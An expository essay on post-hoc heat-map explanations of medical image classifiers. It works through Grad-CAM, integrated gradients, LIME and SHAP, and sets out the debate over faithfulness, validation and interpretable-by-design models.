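# Post-hoc explanations of image-reading AI in high-stakes work: their limits and how experts should validate them

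## What post-hoc explanations of image classifiers are

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. An image classifier is a program that assigns pictures to categories such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Post-hoc explanations of its output are usually heat maps, also called saliency maps, which are overlays that colour each region of the image by its estimated influence on the output. The colours represent attributions, the numbers an explanation method assigns to pixels, regions or features as their shares of the output.

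Most heat maps are local explanations, which explain one output for one image. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) contrasts these with global explanations, which describe how a model behaves as a whole. Some methods work only on neural networks, while others work on any classifier because they need only its inputs and outputs. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from medical imaging, with few studies from manufacturing, climate science and other fields.

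### From pixels to a class score

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a fairly standard network for reading chest X-rays. The network passes small filters over an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern is present at each place. More filters then run over those grids, and this repeats through many layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected the activity of such layers back into pixels for a network trained on everyday photographs. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to entire objects.

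In the X-ray network the last block of layers outputs 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 10 by 10, so that one cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The network averages each map into a single number, multiplies every average by a learned weight, and adds the results to a constant called the bias. The total is the class score:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\bar{A}_k$$

Here $\bar{A}_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, $w_{kc}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias. An S-shaped function turns the score into a probability, and the software flags the finding if the probability passes a threshold. The software uses the same 1,024 averages to score 14 findings, each with its own weights.

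An engineer can print every number in this chain, but the network is still opaque. Hatherley and colleagues, following the philosopher Anders Søgaard, distinguish two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot work out how the training images led to these particular parameters. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell from the parameters why a given input leads to a given output, because there are often millions of parameters, too many for anyone to hold in mind. The last step of the X-ray network is easy to read because it is a weighted sum. But feature map number 611 is the unnamed product of a long series of filters, so knowing its exact weight does not help a radiologist much.

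### What makes a perceptual task high-stakes

Explanations matter most for tasks where errors do serious harm and experts struggle to describe how they do the work. Reading medical images is one such task. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) puts the diagnostic error rate at about 4% in ordinary practice, or some 40 million errors a year worldwide, and at about a third among images that contain an abnormality. A missed lesion can end the diagnostic process early, however much the radiologist knows about the disease, and a false alarm causes anxiety and further procedures.

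The best evidence on whether experts can put what they see into words comes from experiments that leave no time for deliberate search. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes a classic experiment by Kundel and Nodine, in which experienced radiologists saw X-rays for a fifth of a second and still noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 readers 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to score each one from normal to abnormal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median reader reached about 0.81 for mammograms with cancer. For earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer, which showed no visible sign of it, the median was about 0.56, a small effect that 20 of the 23 readers showed.

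Brennan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists again rated briefly shown mammograms better than chance, but did no better than guessing when they had to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. Some of what an expert picks up seems to have no particular location, which is a problem for heat maps because they can only show where something is. One researcher quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* called clinicians "black boxes too". If experts cannot write down their rule, engineers have no written rule to check the network against.

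### Six ways to compute a heat map

If the class score were a plain weighted sum of pixels, the weights would be the explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks with input gradients. Close to the given image, a linear function approximates the score, and its weights are the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel. The map shows their size:

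$$M_i = \left\lvert \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \right\rvert$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $S$ is the score of the chosen class. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot.

A pixel can matter without having a slope, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, even though the input is the only thing that lifted the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the way from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the real one:

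$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. They also depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline is black, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets an attribution of 0, whatever its role. This is a problem on a chest X-ray, where air that has leaked around a lung shows up dark.

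Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its patterns are complex enough to mean something and still have a position. For each feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ cells, the method averages the slopes of the score over the cells, uses that average as a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

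$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the regions that raise this class's score, and negative cells probably belong to another object in the picture. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP can leave the inside of the network alone. They alter the image and record what happens to the output. For occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and tracked the probability $p$ of the correct class. Written as an attribution for the covered region $u$:

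$$O_u = p(x) - p(x \text{ with } u \text{ covered})$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the network's probability for "Pomeranian" and changed its top answer to "tennis ball".

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers many regions at once. The software of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of patches present:

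$$\min_w\ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

For each altered copy $z$, the list $z'$ has a 1 for every patch kept and a 0 for every patch greyed out. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, $\Omega$ keeps the number of patches in the explanation small, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is the attribution of patch $i$. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of this method. A classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" responds to the tone of the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express. And if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the original image, there may be no faithful linear fit.

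SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the players. Start from knowing nothing about the image, reveal its regions one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when region $i$ arrives, and average that over every possible order:

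$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} \frac{\lvert T\rvert!\,(M-\lvert T\rvert-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\bigr)$$

$M$ is the number of regions, $T$ runs over all sets of regions that leave out $i$, and $v(T)$ is the model's expected output when only the regions in $T$ are known. When no regions are known, $v$ is the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for this image and the base value. Since the number of sets doubles with every added region, practical versions use sampling or other shortcuts.

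These methods can disagree even though each has a sensible rationale. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit for the output to the input with value 1, because that input determines the minimum. The Shapley rule assigns half to each input. Both sets of credits sum to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. They also warn that an altered image, such as a half-greyed picture, may lower the score simply because the network was never trained on anything like it.

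### One map worked by hand

Grad-CAM has a predecessor that anyone can compute on paper. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map for networks that end the way the X-ray network does, with pooled feature maps and a weighted sum. Shrink that network to two feature maps of four cells each:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad w_1 = 1, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad w_2 = 0.5$$

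Both maps average 1, since each has a total of 4 spread over four cells. The class score minus its bias is therefore 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. To get the map, skip the averaging and add the weighted grids cell by cell:

$$M = 1\cdot A^1 + 0.5\cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cells of $M$ add up to 6, and dividing by the four cells gives 1.5 again. So the top-left cell supplies two thirds of the score above the bias, and the two bottom cells supply a sixth each. (Zhou and colleagues add up the cells of each feature map instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their score would be 6.) Chapagai and colleagues conclude from this identity that, for networks of this design, the map is a spatial rearrangement of the score and not an independent measurement of the decision.

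Grad-CAM gives the same pattern here. The slope of the score is ¼ for every cell of the first map and ⅛ for every cell of the second, so each Grad-CAM value is a quarter of the corresponding value in $M$. The patterns differ when a weight is negative. With $w_2 = -0.5$, the score minus bias drops to 0.5 and the bottom row of $M$ becomes −1 and −1. Grad-CAM sets that row to zero, so the reader sees one hot corner and none of the evidence against the finding.

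The small grid then has to cover the whole X-ray. Software usually stretches it by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a distance-weighted average of its neighbours. Enlarging $M$ to three by three, with the original values kept in the corners, gives the grid on the left. Dividing by the largest value, 4, gives the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.63 & 0.38 & 0.13 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

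A colour table turns 1 red, middle values yellow or green, and 0 blue, and the program lays the result half-transparent over the X-ray. In the real network, 100 numbers become an overlay of 102,400 pixels, so the smooth outline of the red area comes mostly from interpolation. The largest value always becomes red, so a weak score can look as vivid as a strong one.

### Explanations that are not heat maps

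Heat maps dominate in practice. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, and Grad-CAM alone appeared in 20. The alternatives are:

- Counterfactual images, which show the smallest change to the picture that would flip the prediction, such as the same lung without its hazy patch.
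- Similar past cases, which a program retrieves from the training data so that the reader can compare them with the new one.
- Concept scores, which estimate how much a concept with a human name matters for a class. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes the best-known method, TCAV, which measures how the output changes when the network's internal activity moves in the direction of the concept.
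- Written reasons, in sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such text can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations behind the output.

Some networks classify an image by comparing it with learned prototypes. These networks are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can follow how they work without a separate explainer.

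### Four properties of an explanation

People who call a heat map "good" may mean any of four things. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model used. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person who knows the domain. Localisation is how well the highlighted area overlaps the finding that experts marked. Usefulness is whether the reader does the job better with the explanation than without it.

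Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia as a haze in the patient's lower right lung, and a classifier correctly outputs "pneumonia", but it is responding to a metal marker in the corner of the image. Most of the pneumonia cases in its training data came from a hospital that puts this marker on its X-rays. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, is called a shortcut. Three explanation methods produce three different maps for this prediction.

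| Area highlighted | Faithful? | Plausible? | Localises the finding? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marker in the corner | Yes | No | No | Yes, as a warning about the model |
| The haze in the lower right lung | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps for this patient, but it conceals the fault |
| Healthy tissue in the lower left lung | No | Yes, to a reader who has not yet spotted the haze | No | No, it draws attention to the wrong side |

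The second map is more worrying because it looks like a success to a radiologist. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but their argument also applies to image classifiers. They consider a judge who relies on an explanation of a model that predicts reoffending, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An expert's approval therefore measures how plausible an explanation is, and testing its faithfulness requires experiments on the network itself. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to pass such experiments perfectly, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking instead how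 faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of similar inputs.

Localisation is the easiest of the four to measure, which may be why it is so often used in place of the others. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. With their convolutional network, it did for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists placed by hand. A miss can mean that the explanation method failed, but it can also mean that the method correctly showed the network relying on the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction.

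An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs, and perform better, even though the map never reflects what the classifier computed. A faithful explanation can also fail to be useful. If the network in the pneumonia example did respond to the haze, a map of the haze would be faithful, plausible and well localised, but it would add nothing for a radiologist who had already noticed the haze.

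Usefulness also has several parts, which Ud Din and colleagues separate: whether clinicians understand an explanation, whether they trust the output more, whether their diagnoses improve, whether they can act on the explanation, whether they prefer it to others, and whether it keeps them from accepting a wrong output.

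## The case for explaining opaque models and the case for testing them instead

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model, and people draw opposite conclusions from that. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, describes two camps. Supporters of the explanation view think an approximate account of a model's output is worth giving to clinicians and patients. Supporters of the validation view would rather put the effort into measuring how often the model is right, for whom and where. The camps are closer than these labels suggest. Gerdes favours explanations but only alongside thorough testing in real clinics, and Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations in medicine, also call for detailed monitoring of systems after they go on sale. The camps disagree about how much an explanation adds to a model that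 has passed its tests.

### Why an approximation might be enough

Opacity causes several problems at once, according to Hatherley and colleagues. A clinician who cannot follow a model's reasoning may have no justification for accepting its output, may fail to notice that it is biased against some patients, and has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. They see no reason to expect one tool to fix all of this, so they ask only whether post-hoc explanations help. Their argument has four steps:

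1. Human experts' explanations often do not match the mental process behind their judgements, and people rely on them anyway.
2. So an explanation that does not copy a model's reasoning may still be worth having, depending on what it does for the user.
3. Post-hoc explanations can give users a functional understanding of the model, make clinician and model more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions.
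4. These explanations can also mislead people or make them overconfident, but so can human ones, and developers can reduce the risk.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe functional understanding as knowing what something does without knowing how it does it. Most drivers understand their brakes this way. Hatherley and colleagues treat the ability to predict a system's behavior as the sign of such understanding. In their view, a doctor who can predict how the output would change if the image changed has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give it. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. Their main evidence that explanations improve accuracy is a trial in which radiologists with heat maps were more likely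 to follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones.

The help with justification is more doubtful, as Hatherley and colleagues' own example shows. They imagine a manager who turns down a proposal because it threatens the manager's own role, but who blames the budget. A lack of money is a good justification but a poor guide to what the manager will do next, because finding the money would not change the decision. An unfaithful heat map has the same defect. In the pneumonia example, the map showed the haze but the network responded to the metal marker. The doctor therefore has a respectable reason for today's diagnosis but a wrong idea of what the network will output for the next patient, who has the haze but no marker. So functional understanding, the first of the three benefits, needs a fair amount of faithfulness. The explanation does not have to copy the whole computation, but it has to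 be right about which changes to the image would change the output.

To address the risks, Hatherley and colleagues suggest that developers show several explanations instead of one, make clinicians wait 30 seconds for the model's advice, or have them commit to their own judgement before seeing it. These measures are sensible, but the last two would work just as well for a model without explanations.

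### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

The case for post-hoc explanation is stronger in research. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists learn from an opaque model by going back and forth between its behaviour, an explanation method, their own knowledge of the field, and experiments. An explanation may simplify, as scientific models routinely do, provided that researchers state where it simplifies and test its implications. Oh calls this condition "bounded factivity".

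Oh's main case is a study of the pancreas by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on stained tissue sections to detect type 2 diabetes. The explanations suggested that the best network relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue rather than on beta cells, which make insulin and are the focus of most thinking about the disease. Klein and colleagues then used what they saw to define quantities they could measure without the network, such as the distance in micrometres between fat cells and islets (the clusters of hormone-producing cells). They tested these with statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. In patients with diabetes, the islets were significantly closer to fat cells, which might mean that fat cells affect how the islets work.

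Oh concedes that this is a single case, and that "bounded factivity" does not yet come with any measure of how much simplification is too much. Two years later, Oh and Jin set a stricter limit. They describe a chain of approximations:

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Here $f$ is the phenomenon, $h^*$ is the model that approximates it, and $g^*$ is the explanation that approximates the model. Tests of reliability compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Even perfect results on both would not show that the model arrives at its outputs in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Suppose every pneumonia X-ray ever taken carried the metal marker, and no other X-ray did. A network could then predict pneumonia without error from the marker, and a perfectly faithful map would highlight the marker, even though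 markers do not cause pneumonia. Oh and Jin therefore hold that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can at most suggest hypotheses, which need outside support from theory or experiment before they deserve to be taken seriously.

The pancreas study fits this account well. Klein and colleagues used the heat maps to decide where to look and relied on measurements to support the finding. Even strong critics of explanations accept such uses. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), allow that researchers may generate testable hypotheses from many different approximations to an opaque model. But a radiologist with a patient waiting usually cannot spend months checking a hypothesis, as a research team can.

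### Why testing might be enough

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people hope, when used to explain decisions about individual patients. They propose rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to these goals. Internal validation tests a model on fresh cases from the source of its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere. For example, a hospital can check whether a model works worse for women by counting its errors among women. Ghassemi and colleagues also warn against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. In a passage that Gerdes quotes, they say that the use of an opaque system is justified by its "reliable and experimentally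 confirmed performance", not by "just-so rationalisations".

*The Allure of Simplicity* reaches a similar starting point through philosophy. It treats opacity as a problem only insofar as it may keep a model from working on new data or keep clinicians and machines from making good decisions together, both of which a hospital can measure.

Some of the best examples supporting the validation view come from the history of medicine. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, take the philosopher Alex John London as the view's representative. London argues that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making", because doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood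 for decades without being sure why it works. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* adds general anaesthesia and the common antidepressants, and observes that physicians nevertheless understand the risks and benefits of anaesthesia.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop early because more of the people taking the supplements developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that careful testing has to come before the demand to know how something works, because patients suffer when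 the order is reversed.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the comparison with drugs is misguided. They argue that a diagnostic network is more like an X-ray machine than a pill, and hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to recognise and control the ways they can fail. They add that ignorance of how a drug works is nothing to be proud of. This is a fair objection to anyone content with ignorance, but it weakens London's main point less. An X-ray operator needs to know how the machine fails, and people can learn a good deal about how a network fails by testing it.

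In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) question whether a doctor has reason to believe an explanation of an opaque algorithm. A doctor who sees a heat map may believe that it shows how the algorithm works. But the procedure that produced the heat map may itself be biased or ignore variables that matter, and the doctor can inspect that procedure no better than the algorithm, so the explanation only moves the opacity from one to the other. Durán and Jongsma would base trust on reliability instead. Under their framework, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if there are good outside indications that the algorithm is reliable. Theunissen and Browning list some of these: developers have validated the algorithm on cases outside the training data, compared it with competing and earlier systems, and consulted experts at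 every stage of the design.

The argument that explanations only move the opacity elsewhere works better against some methods than others. Durán and Jongsma describe $P$ as a separate algorithm, and Babic and colleagues likewise have in mind a second model fitted to the outputs of the first. LIME works this way, but Grad-CAM and the gradient methods compute their maps directly from the network's own numbers. Part of the objection still applies to these methods, because the doctor needs some reason to think the map answers the question at hand. That reason has to come from testing the explanation method, much as trust in the network comes from testing the network.

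Durán and Jongsma think that reliability can justify a belief ("this lesion is probably malignant") without justifying the action that follows, which takes further deliberation. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The first reason they discuss is this gap between a justified belief and a justified action.

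### Ersatz understanding

Babic and colleagues go further and argue that post-hoc explanations leave people worse off than no explanation. The rationale an explanation method produces need not be the actual reason for the output, or even be causally connected to it. A reader will probably not learn how the model works but will feel that they have. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding" and compare it to fool's gold.

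They give several more specific reasons. A change to a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on post-hoc rationales may look for the cause in the wrong place. Many systems chain together several opaque components, each of which would need its own partial explanation. Users tend to turn the explanations they are given into a neat story and become overconfident. If regulators approved only models that a simple explanation can approximate, they might exclude the most accurate ones, particularly for images.

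Hatherley and colleagues answer that this is the wrong standard. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that idealisations and thought experiments help scientists understand things despite being literally false. Oh makes the same reply, but on the condition that the user knows where the explanation departs from the truth.

Heat maps often fail that condition. A physicist who calculates with a frictionless surface knows that friction is missing and roughly what difference it makes. A radiologist who looks at a Grad-CAM overlay may well not know that negative values were discarded or that the outline was interpolated, and so may not recognise the map as an idealisation. Training could fix some of this, so the objection is not decisive, but a defender of heat maps needs more than the comparison with physics.

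The idea of functional understanding at least suggests a way to tell real understanding from ersatz understanding. Researchers could show people a set of X-rays with heat maps, then give them altered X-rays and ask what the model will output. If they predict better than people who saw only the outputs, they have learned something about the model, but if they only feel more confident, Babic and colleagues are right that their understanding is ersatz.

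Babic and colleagues also propose a way to gain functional understanding without a heat map. They would let users request outputs for varied inputs, so that a doctor can change something and see how the model's output changes. Something like this already happens when a neonatologist and the parents of an extremely premature baby use a computer decision aid together to see how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. Defenders of heat maps therefore have to show that users learn more, or learn faster, from a map than from a few minutes of trying different inputs, and none of the arguments above establish that.

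### One patient and the next hospital

Validation measures how accurate a system is on average, but it doesn't explain a recommendation for an individual patient. Gerdes retells a scenario from Bjerring and Busch in which an accurate but opaque system ranks the treatment options for a breast cancer patient and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it recommends this for her. In Bjerring and Busch's view, she therefore cannot give informed consent, and she and her doctor cannot meaningfully share the decision.

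A model's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on some groups of patients. If a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 900 right, it might be right on 760 of 800 (95%) from the X-ray department but only 140 of 200 (70%) taken at the bedsides of patients too ill to move. The overall accuracy of 90% would be badly misleading for a doctor in intensive care.

The validators reply that we can compute narrower averages. London wants each system restricted to the tasks for which someone has confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Doctors already work with averages, since a patient is seldom quite like the people in the trial that supports her treatment. This is a good reply, but it does not help with a group that nobody thought to count separately, or give the woman with breast cancer a reason she can weigh against her own wishes.

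It is unclear whether a heat map would help a doctor judge an individual prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues hold that explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for individual cases, because users often cannot tell whether a particular explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues, who argue for explainable AI, dispute this in general but largely concede it for images, where heat maps are most common. If an explanation of a prediction from health records highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether glucose ought to matter. Pixels have no such meaning individually, so when a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney but cannot tell whether the network recognised one.

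A system's average accuracy can also fail to hold in a new setting. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred, dim or off-centre, and the system did far worse on these or could not read them at all. It became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. Accuracy can also fall over time as conditions change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. That was arguably defensible when hospitals had little else to go on. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and Theunissen and Browning think it was no longer defensible to keep using the algorithm without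 testing it.

Validators see these cases as the result of too little validation. London asks for tests on several data sets from different settings, trials against ordinary care before deployment, and regular audits afterwards. Gerdes suggests pilot phases in which staff assess the system's outputs but do not yet act on them. These proposals are hard to disagree with, and a heat map would not have improved the poor photographs in the eye clinics. But testing takes time and money, and Cinà and colleagues point out that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date quickly. They consider the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy, because developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. However, this use involves engineers examining many images at once, and even Ghassemi and colleagues accept that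 explanations may help there.

Theunissen and Browning conclude that accuracy scores and heat maps both leave out what a doctor most needs to know, and they propose an "institutional explanation" instead. It covers the system's intended purpose, its training data, how clinicians took part in its design, where it is likely to fail, and how often it will be audited. For example, a dermatologist who knows that a melanoma detector was trained mainly on pictures of light skin knows when to be careful with it, even without a heat map. They also describe how doctors pressed a friend of one of them to accept another round of chemotherapy because a system predicted that it would lower her risk of recurrence. The doctors could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when it had last been evaluated.

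Their best example uses patient records instead of images. A neural network predicted that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, which struck doctors as absurd. London answers that the network was right about the data: patients with asthma receive such prompt and intensive care that fewer of them die. Theunissen and Browning agree, but add that an accuracy score would not have reassured the doctors. An explanation that ranked the most important features would have correctly put asthma at the top and left the doctors just as puzzled. They needed someone to tell them that the predictions depended on each kind of patient receiving the usual care.

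Gerdes describes a smaller example, an algorithm at a knee clinic in Copenhagen that looks for osteoarthritis and decides which patients go straight to an MRI scan, in line with Danish guidelines. Its developers did not train it for exceptions, such as a patient with osteoarthritis who also has a broken leg and does need the scan. A radiologist who knows this can overrule the algorithm in such cases. Gerdes thinks that neither the radiologist nor the patient needs a post-hoc explanation here, because the stakes are low, but would require one in cases like the breast cancer decision. Theunissen and Browning argue from cases like these, not from experiments, so it remains an open question whether institutional explanations improve decisions.

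### Is a heat map like a colleague's explanation?

Much of the defence rests on a comparison with people. Radiologists cannot fully report how they spot a tumour, and their explanations are often biased, yet hospitals still rely on them. Hatherley and colleagues find it unclear why anyone should hold software to a higher standard. Gerdes mentions the possible reason that doctors answer for their mistakes, unlike AI systems. A more basic weakness in the comparison is that people can question a colleague further and usually know something about how often the colleague has been right, so they do not rely on the content of an explanation alone.

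Suppose a radiologist says that a patient has pneumonia because of a haze in the lower right lung. Another doctor can ask why the haze is not fluid or a collapsed section of lung, or whether an older X-ray showed the same thing. The answers may add information, and a bad answer is a warning. A heat map over the same haze only marks its location, which is equally compatible with pneumonia, fluid and collapse.

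Oh answers that researchers can examine the inside of a network far more systematically than anyone can examine a human mind. This is true, and it may be the defenders' best argument. Someone with access to the network can erase the metal marker from the X-ray, run the image again and see whether the output changes. They can repeat this on a thousand images. But this tests the model directly, and a clinician who has only a finished overlay cannot do it. It takes an engineer, or a clinician with software that allows them to alter the image, as Babic and colleagues recommend.

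Theunissen and Browning describe how a doctor might defend their reliability in recognising skin cancer by citing years of looking at pictures under a supervisor, the skin types and conditions they know best, and being right much more often than not. Almost none of this concerns the doctor's reasoning in a particular case. If people justify trust in experts this way, the comparison with human explanations supports validation and institutional explanations at least as much as it supports heat maps.

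A validated model has a track record of this kind, but that record doesn't cover its heat maps. A network can be right 95% of the time while its maps highlight areas it didn't use, or while they correctly show what it used but don't help anyone spot the other 5%. To establish a track record for the maps, someone would have to review many past cases, note what each map highlighted, and check whether that matched what the network used and whether the diagnosis was correct. They would have to repeat this at the next hospital, for the same reasons that validators give for retesting the model.

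## The case for models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models for high-stakes decisions that people can read directly, so that the computation is the explanation. Supporters of explanation and supporters of validation both start with an opaque network instead, and disagree about what should accompany it.

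### An explanation that always matched would be the model

Rudin's central argument is that an explanation of a model too complicated to follow must differ from the model on some inputs. If it agreed on every possible input, it could replace the model. If explanations are right 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which ones are wrong has reason to doubt all of them and, Rudin adds, the model too.

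An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Courts in the United States use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a fitted model can use race to reproduce scores that were calculated without it.

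Rudin instead objects that heat maps show where a network responds but not what it does with that part of the image. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem from readers.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is stronger against LIME than against Grad-CAM, as is Durán and Jongsma's objection. A Grad-CAM map makes no predictions, so it has none that could differ from the network's. A class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the class score, so it is not false, though it is incomplete. The husky example is a better argument against such maps.

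An explanation method that is sometimes wrong may still be useful. Hospitals can use diagnostic models that are sometimes wrong if they know how often the models err and for which patients. Jacovi and Goldberg treat explanations the same way when they propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular task. Rudin's conclusion that developers should build readable models instead also requires that readable models of similar accuracy exist and that people benefit from reading them.

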